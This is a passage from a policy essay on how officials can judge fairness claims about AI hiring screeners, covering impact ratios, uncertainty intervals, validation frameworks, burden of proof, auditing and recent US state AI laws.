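Federal agencies set the 0.8 threshold in 1978, so the vendor can't have picked it to suit its result. But Salaudeen and colleagues point out that even with a perfect measurement, a claim can be invalid if the threshold doesn't suit the context or the consequences of a mistake. The vendor treats a ratio above 0.8 as proof of compliance, although the agencies use the threshold to treat lower ratios as a warning sign.

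The threshold may also lose some of its official backing. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC projected that its withdrawal of the interpretive guidelines would take effect in January 2027, though the commission says this would not affect how other agencies apply them. A vendor that relies on the threshold should say what would replace it.

The parties also need to agree in advance how to treat uncertainty. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives an invented example of a law firm testing an AI research assistant, where the firm will accept serious defects in at most 3 percent of memos after a lawyer has reviewed them. One defect in 200 memos supports the claim, because the upper limit on the true rate is 2.35 percent. Two in 200 leave it unresolved, with an upper limit of 3.11 percent, and 18 in 200 defeat it. If the official applied the same kind of rule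 to the screener with a threshold of 0.80, the vendor's claim would be unresolved.

The claim should lapse if the software, the cutoff, the job or the mix of applicants changes. The official could also set a trigger based on later results, but it should not require proof that the ratio is below 0.80. Suppose the employer checks another 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the men's rate stays at 20 percent. The whole interval would lie below 0.80 only if 130 or fewer women were selected, a ratio of at most 0.65. It would be more useful to require a larger test whenever the observed ratio drops below 0.80. If the true ratio stayed at 0.85, this would cause a false alarm about one time in four, and each false alarm would lead only to a retest.

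### The strongest conclusion

Freiesleben and Zezulka describe validation as a cycle in which people define an inference, state its conditions, collect evidence for and against them, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. For the screener, the narrowed version would read roughly like this:

*For this employer's customer service jobs, this version of the screener, at a cutoff that about a fifth of applicants clear, selected women at 85 percent of the rate for men. Allowing for sampling error, the true ratio is probably between 0.71 and 1.02.*

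The old career-gap rule had a ratio of 0.67. The interval excludes a disparity that large, so the official has decent evidence that the new screener is better than the old one. The official doesn't have evidence that the new screener meets the four-fifths rule, treats women and men alike, or would do as well for another employer.

### Four published proposals

Researchers have proposed several formats for such arguments.

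The closest to a regulator's needs is the Validity Case from Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. An institution answers seven questions about each claim it uses to make a decision, including what could undermine the inference and who must answer a challenge. An assessor then reaches one of four findings, and each has its own consequence:

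1. If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution rewords or withdraws it.
2. If the claim makes sense but the evidence is too weak, the institution gets more evidence, narrows the use or does not rely on the claim.
3. If the evidence supports a limited use, the assessor permits only that use and requires monitoring.
4. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution suspends the affected use and reconsiders past decisions.

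The vendor's claim about the four-fifths rule would get the second finding, and the narrowed claim could get the third.

Mukundan and colleagues also show how an employer can base several claims on one score. In their example, the employer automatically rejects applicants who a model predicts will leave within a year, and managers describe a low score as a sign of poor diligence. Even if the model accurately predicts departures among past employees, that doesn't show that it works for people the employer would never have hired before, that it measures diligence, or that rejecting low scorers improves recruitment. The assessor would require the employer to drop the word "diligence" and stop the automatic rejections until it had evidence for them.

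*ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method for designing school exams. It divides a benchmark into five parts: the ability it should measure, the pool of test items, the way systems receive the items, the choice of items from the pool, and the scoring. Designers must describe, justify and support their choices in each part, using a 20-question worksheet. To complete the worksheet for the paired-name test, the vendor would have to defend its one-point cutoff for matching marks. The worksheet is less useful for the impact ratio, which comes from real applicants rather than test items.

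| Proposal | What it adds | What its designers tried it on |
|---|---|---|
| Validity Case | A consequence for each finding, and a duty to answer challenges | Hypothetical hiring, medical and legal cases |
| Salaudeen and colleagues | A way to match the evidence to the size of the claim | Published AI benchmarks, including one of graduate-level science questions |
| Evidence-centered benchmark design | A record of the reason for each design choice | Three language benchmarks |
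| Reynolds | A check on whether separate studies fit together | An invented law firm and simulated data |

No regulator appears to have tried any of the four methods. Mukundan and colleagues and Reynolds both call for studies of whether their methods improve decisions. Liu and colleagues used the worksheet to examine three benchmarks and found that all three lacked justification for many design choices. This shows that the worksheet can reveal gaps in a benchmark's documentation, but not that it would help officials make fewer mistakes.

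### When sound studies don't fit together

The screener's developer, its vendor and the employer using it may each supply part of the evidence. Reynolds argues that studies can each be sound and still fail to support a conclusion together. They may concern different things, for example if one tests a model and another tests a product built from it. Companies selling legal research tools advertised that searching real legal databases kept the tools from making up citations. A later evaluation cited by Reynolds found made-up or false information in more than 17 percent of answers from two leading companies' tools.

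To catch such mismatches, Reynolds compares five features of each study: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. If one study ends with a model's marks and the next begins with recruiters' decisions, someone must supply evidence connecting the two.

Studies can match on all five features and still mislead. Suppose the employer has recruiters review everyone the screener rejected, including 240 qualified men and 260 qualified women. The employer correctly reports that recruiters reinstated 100 of these 500 people, or 20 percent, and nobody else. The vendor combines this with its own figures and predicts that the ratio will rise to 0.90. But the recruiters reinstated 70 men and 30 women.

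| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener alone | 200 | 170 | 0.85 |
| After review, as the vendor predicts | 248 | 222 | 0.90 |
| After review, in fact | 270 | 200 | 0.74 |

Both studies were accurate and covered the same people. The prediction failed because the vendor needed the rescue rate for each sex, but the employer reported only the average. An official should therefore require each party to report results in enough detail for the next party's calculation.

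The employer could also skip the calculation and count the men and women who get interviews. Reynolds calls this replacement, because direct evidence takes the place of the chain. Replacement is usually the better choice when the official must judge one employer's process. The chain is still useful before a product has users, and afterwards to find out whether the software or the recruiters caused a gap.

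### A well-written argument can still be wrong

A skilled writer could fill in every row of the first table for a bad product, and with AI this now takes little effort. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts such arguments and software checks that every claim either links to at least one piece of evidence or is labeled as an assumption that needs a person's approval. This check would not catch a vendor that linked "no disparate impact" to the paired-name report, which is real evidence about something else. Mukundan and colleagues warn that a completed template gives no assurance by itself. Reynolds makes the same point about the audit form and adds that an evaluator can narrow a failing claim until it passes.

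The official should therefore require tests of rival explanations. Mukundan and colleagues explain why more data may not be enough. Let o be what a tester observes and z the hidden cause. The data can reveal p(o), the probability of each observation, but any account of how causes relate to observations, q(z | o), fits the same data:

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

The difference between the 200 men and 170 women could be due to chance. The screener might have learned to use employment dates to detect and penalize career gaps, even though the vendor removed the explicit rule. Or it might favor words that men use more often than women to describe the same work. A larger sample could rule out chance, but it could not distinguish between the other two explanations.

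To test whether employment dates explain the gap between men's and women's selections, the vendor could hide the dates and run the same 2,000 applications again. If women's selections rose from 170 to 190 and men's stayed at 200, the dates would account for two-thirds of the gap. The official, or a group that represents applicants, should choose some of the rival explanations to test, since a vendor will tend to pick ones it expects to rule out.

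The file should also include tests with unfavorable results. Suppose the true ratio is 0.80 and the vendor tests five separate samples of 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The chance that at least one sample gives a ratio of 0.85 or higher is nearly four in five. The vendor could submit only that sample, and every figure in the argument would be correct. If it had to submit all five, the official could pool them and would probably get a ratio close to 0.80. To make selective reporting harder, the vendor should register each test, its threshold and its planned analysis before running it.

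Vendors may respond by testing less to avoid bad results. The official can reduce this incentive by setting a minimum number of tests and by not holding an early failure against a vendor that fixed the fault. The fixed version would have to pass a test on new applicants, because the vendor could have tuned it to the applicants in the earlier test.

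## Who should have to make the argument, and what should follow if it fails?

Someone has to pay for the tests behind a validity argument, and when the results are inconclusive, whoever carries the burden of proof loses. The vendor's impact ratio of 0.85 had an interval from 0.71 to 1.02, so the data can't settle whether the true ratio is at least 0.80. The vendor would lose if it had to prove that the ratio is at least 0.80, and a rejected woman would lose if she had to prove that it is lower.

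### Who should carry the burden?

| Party | Reason to choose it | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | It knows the training data and can fix a fault in every product built on the model. | It doesn't know which jobs, applicants or cutoffs the model will meet. |
| Product vendor | It can test the whole product and spread the cost over many customers. | It rarely sees who gets hired, and it profits from a good result. |
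| Organization that uses the system | It makes the decision, sets the cutoff and holds the records. | It usually can't inspect or change the model. |
| Person challenging the system | Lawful products escape the cost of proof unless someone has a complaint. | An applicant sees only one rejection. |

Testing each company separately can miss a disparity. Suppose one company's parser rejects incomplete résumés, a vendor's ranking tool discards low scorers, and the employer's own filter selects from the rest. Each stage passes 50 percent of the men who reach it and 45 percent of the women, so each company can report a ratio of 0.90. But out of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who apply, about 125 men and 91 women get interviews, a ratio of 0.73.

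The employer in this example can find the disparity by counting interviews, so Sharma and Molamohammadi go too far when they argue that no single party could audit such a system even if they all cooperated. Assigning responsibility for the disparity is much harder. Equalizing any one of the three stages would raise the overall ratio to 0.81, so each company can say that another should act.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires courts hearing discrimination claims under state law to divide responsibility between developers (including vendors) and deployers (the organizations that use the system) according to their relative fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the product as the developer intended or marketed it.

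The law also voids contract clauses that make one company pay for the other's own discrimination, so Holland & Knight (2026) advises an immediate review of vendor contracts. Vendors can no longer transfer this risk to their customers, which gives them a good reason to test. But a court would struggle to divide fault among the three companies in the example. The law doesn't expand applicants' rights to collect the full amount from either company, so an applicant who sues only the employer may recover only part of the loss.

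The employer should answer to the applicant for the whole process, and the vendor and developer should have to supply the evidence that only they have. The companies could then argue among themselves about who pays. A small employer might have to pay first for a fault it couldn't see, and it couldn't recover the money if the vendor went bankrupt. That risk should still fall on the employer rather than the applicant, because the employer chose the product.

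### Who should check it?

Self-assessment is cheap and uses the knowledge of the people who built the system, but those people want it to pass. Paid auditors bring outside expertise, though a company that chooses its auditor can avoid strict ones. Public bodies don't depend on the company's fees and can have legal power to demand records, but they may lack staff. For example, Colorado's AI law covers hiring, housing, lending, education and other areas, and the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time position.

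California is the first state to certify independent organizations that verify AI companies' safety claims (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Certification can exclude incompetent auditors, but companies can still choose a lenient one. A regulator could prevent that by assigning the auditor and collecting the fee from the company.

Independent auditors also need access. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that New York's hiring law lets vendors cite trade secrets to avoid taking part in an audit, and that job platforms don't have to share the applicant data employers need. They also cite an analysis of 116 audits filed under the law that found missing demographic data and opaque methods.

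Self-assessment combined with random public checks may be the most practical approach. If an agency re-audited one filing in 20, a vendor with 20 misleading filings would have a 64 percent chance of having at least one of them re-audited. A second check can find problems that the first check missed. In New York, state auditors found 17 possible violations where the city had found one.

### Can an outsider show that a fairer system was possible?

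In an American disparate-impact case, the claimant may have to show that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the employer as well. For an AI system, that seems to require training a rival model, which few claimants can afford. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose showing that a better model could exist without building it at full size:

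1. The claimant obtains test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the contested model's size and the amount of data used to train it.
2. The claimant trains small models with different penalties for a gap between groups.
3. For each small model, the claimant plots prediction error against the gap. The lower edge of the points is the frontier, the lowest error found at each gap.
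4. The claimant fits a formula that describes how the frontier moves as models and data sets grow, and uses it to estimate the frontier for a model as large as the contested one.

Suppose the contested screener's average scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, differ by 10 points between two groups. If the estimated frontier shows that a model of the same size could predict equally well with a gap of 4 points, about 6 points of the gap were avoidable. The claimant can make this comparison without seeing the contested model's inner workings.

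Because the formula has seven constants, Cen and colleagues estimate that a claimant could fit it with as few as seven small models. That would be cheap, but it would leave little or no data for checking the fit. In their own experiments, they trained a model three times at each of 100 penalty settings. A realistic audit would probably need far more than seven small models, but still no large ones.

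Cen and colleagues call their estimate conservative because any search will miss some good models, so the real frontier should be at least as favorable to the claimant. This reasoning is convincing for the small models that the claimant actually trains, but less convincing for the extrapolation, since several curves fitted the same points well. They even suggest that a claimant might choose a curve below all the points, which would make the alternatives look better than any model found so far.

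The experiments also used 10,000 invented people with 20 numerical features each, not résumés. The method measures the gap in average scores, but an employer selects people who score above a cutoff, so a model on the frontier could still fail the four-fifths rule at a strict cutoff. The theory lets models use a person's group as an input, and an employer could object that using such a model would itself be disparate treatment.

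Cen and colleagues don't know whether courts would accept this evidence as proof. They suggest it could instead persuade a judge to order the company to disclose more data or give access to the model, which seems a more realistic use. Under the Justice Department's narrow reading of the law, the claimant loses if an alternative's effectiveness is reasonably debatable, and an extrapolated curve would be easy to debate.

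Vendors could search for alternatives more easily, because they already have the model and the data. Cen and colleagues cite a proposal by Black and colleagues to require companies to conduct a reasonable search before deploying a system. A vendor could record which alternatives it tried and why it rejected them, but it could not be required to find the least discriminatory model, because other researchers have proved that this problem is computationally intractable in general.

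### What should a good score earn?

The legal benefit of a good score affects which score a vendor reports. The screener, for example, rejected 30 percent of the qualified people in both group A and group B but had an impact ratio of 0.60. If a good score on any recognized fairness metric earned a presumption of compliance, as following a harmonised standard does in the EU, the vendor would report the equal error rates, and the challenger would have to rebut the presumption. If equal error rates were a complete defense, the impact ratio would not matter. If they were only one piece of evidence, the challenger could respond with the impact ratio, and choosing the flattering metric would help the vendor much less.

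Vendors can reasonably argue for a larger reward, because a company may decide not to test if it gains nothing from a good result and fears that a bad one will help someone sue it.

California's new privacy rules offer such a reward. From January 1, 2027, businesses that let software make important decisions without human involvement must let people opt out or appeal to a human. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a hiring tool is exempt if it is used only to assess ability to do the job and works for that purpose "without unlawfully discriminating". This condition sensibly covers both validity and discrimination instead of relying on one favorable score. However, a business may in practice decide for itself that it qualifies, and its applicants then lose the chance to make an appeal that might have exposed a mistake.

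Colorado now gives much less weight to compliance paperwork. Its 2024 AI law would have required users of AI systems to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The state replaced that law in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement drops the duty to conduct impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

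Under the new law, developers must tell deployers about a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations. Deployers must notify people that they use such a system, explain its role within 30 days of an unfavorable decision, and give people a chance to correct wrong data. They must also offer human review where this is commercially reasonable. Meeting these duties "is not a defense" to a discrimination claim. Mills reports that following NIST's risk management framework can be a defense, but the new law's text contains no such provision. Insurers that fall under a separate state law on unfair discrimination by algorithms do count as compliant in their insurance business.

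The new law therefore gives vendors little reason to choose a flattering metric, but it doesn't require them to measure discrimination. It may also take effect before the state can enforce it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the 2024 law that the new one replaces, and a court suspended enforcement. LawFuel reports that the suspension also covers the new law. It would end 14 days after the court rules on a request that xAI will file once the state finishes its rules.

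A sensible compromise would be a narrow presumption that contrary evidence can overturn. A good result on the paired-name test could justify presuming that names rarely change a mark, provided the regulator chose the test. The result should not justify any presumption about career gaps, and a large disparity among real applicants should still require an explanation.

### What should follow if the argument fails?

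The remedy should depend on which part of the argument failed. As in the Validity Case, the official can narrow the approved use or ask for more evidence, but the evidence should be due by a fixed date. Otherwise, a doubtful product could stay in use indefinitely while testing continues.

Withdrawing a product makes sense when good evidence shows an unjustified disparity, but something has to replace it. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend that employers decide in advance what result will trigger suspension and how people will screen applications in the meantime. Human recruiters can discriminate too, so the employer should also record selection rates for the manual process. Contracts should specify who fixes a fault, by when, and who pays, because an employer often can't change the vendor's model and the vendor can't change the employer's settings.

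Fixing the product doesn't help people it has already rejected. The career-gap rule excluded 20 of 50 women and 5 of 50 men, so recruiters could reread those 25 applications and offer interviews for the next suitable openings. For a more complicated system, the employer would need to know which version, cutoff and manual changes affected each decision. Colorado requires companies to keep compliance records for three years but doesn't specify much of what they must contain, so the records may not be detailed enough to reproduce a decision.

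Colorado's other remedies mostly suit procedural mistakes. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to correct a violation of the new law before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. That grace period is reasonable for a missing notice. The right to human review can correct an individual mistake, but a reviewer who sees one rejected résumé cannot tell that women are rejected more often than men.

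### Would the cost shut out small firms?

Businesses have a legitimate concern about cost. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that Colorado had published no estimate of its rules' cost. The Chamber wanted at least 12 months to comply after the final rules, or a grace period or staged deadlines. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", which gives a careful small firm little basis for planning. EPIC, a privacy group, joined two other consumer organizations in asking for stronger rules instead.

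How much a firm has to show should depend mainly on how many people its system affects and what they stand to lose. A tool that rejects applicants needs a full validity argument, while one that suggests interview times might need only a short description. A firm's size is a poor guide to the harm it can do, since a vendor with ten employees might screen a million applicants. California's rules still exempt businesses with less than about $28 million in annual revenue, unless they handle the data of at least 100,000 people or households or make most of their money from selling or sharing data. Colorado has no such exemption.

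Small employers can also share the cost. If 50 employers evenly split a $100,000 study of the same product, each would pay $2,000. They would often have to pool their data anyway, because an employer with 100 male and 100 female applicants a year would need 93 years to collect the 9,300 of each that the vendor's claim requires.

Shared studies can hide a disparity at a single employer, which is also a serious weakness of New York's pooled audits. The group could test every cutoff its members use and look closely at unusual filters, but some uncertainty would remain. An official who approves the product for small employers is partly accepting the risk of a missed disparity on behalf of those employers' applicants.

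### Can better measurement delay justice?

Another objection is that debates about measurement hide questions of power. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that benchmarks become unofficial standards, and that prestige and trust then go to the well-funded companies best able to compete on them. They draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea of structural injustice, in which ordinary practices that each seem defensible together cause harm, even if nobody intends it. Smaller laboratories lose influence over research, data labelers often have low and unstable pay, and test questions may reflect mainly Western concerns.

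Branford and Kraft also describe how companies can exploit a test. Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said the team behind Llama 4 used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. A vendor could similarly send a regulator a specially tuned version of its screener, which is a good reason for the regulator to test the version employers use.

Branford and Kraft go too far when they write that many prominent benchmarks only mislead the public and shut outsiders out, because measurement can also expose an imbalance of power. Some of their own evidence comes from measurement, including a study of 20 question-answering benchmarks that found several with too many questions about men and Western places. But they are right that improving a test does not settle who chooses the harm it measures. A detailed validity argument could shut outsiders out further if only the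 vendor's and the official's experts can follow it. Groups representing applicants should help choose the harms and comparison groups before testing starts, and have money to hire their own experts.

Officials also shouldn't wait for a perfect metric when they have direct evidence. If the employer's written policy rejects everyone with a career gap, officials can count the women and men it excludes and ask the employer to justify it. In harder cases, the vendor's incentives depend on the default. The vendor benefits from every further study if the product stays on sale until someone proves that it discriminates, but has a reason to hurry if approval expires on a fixed date unless it supplies the missing data.
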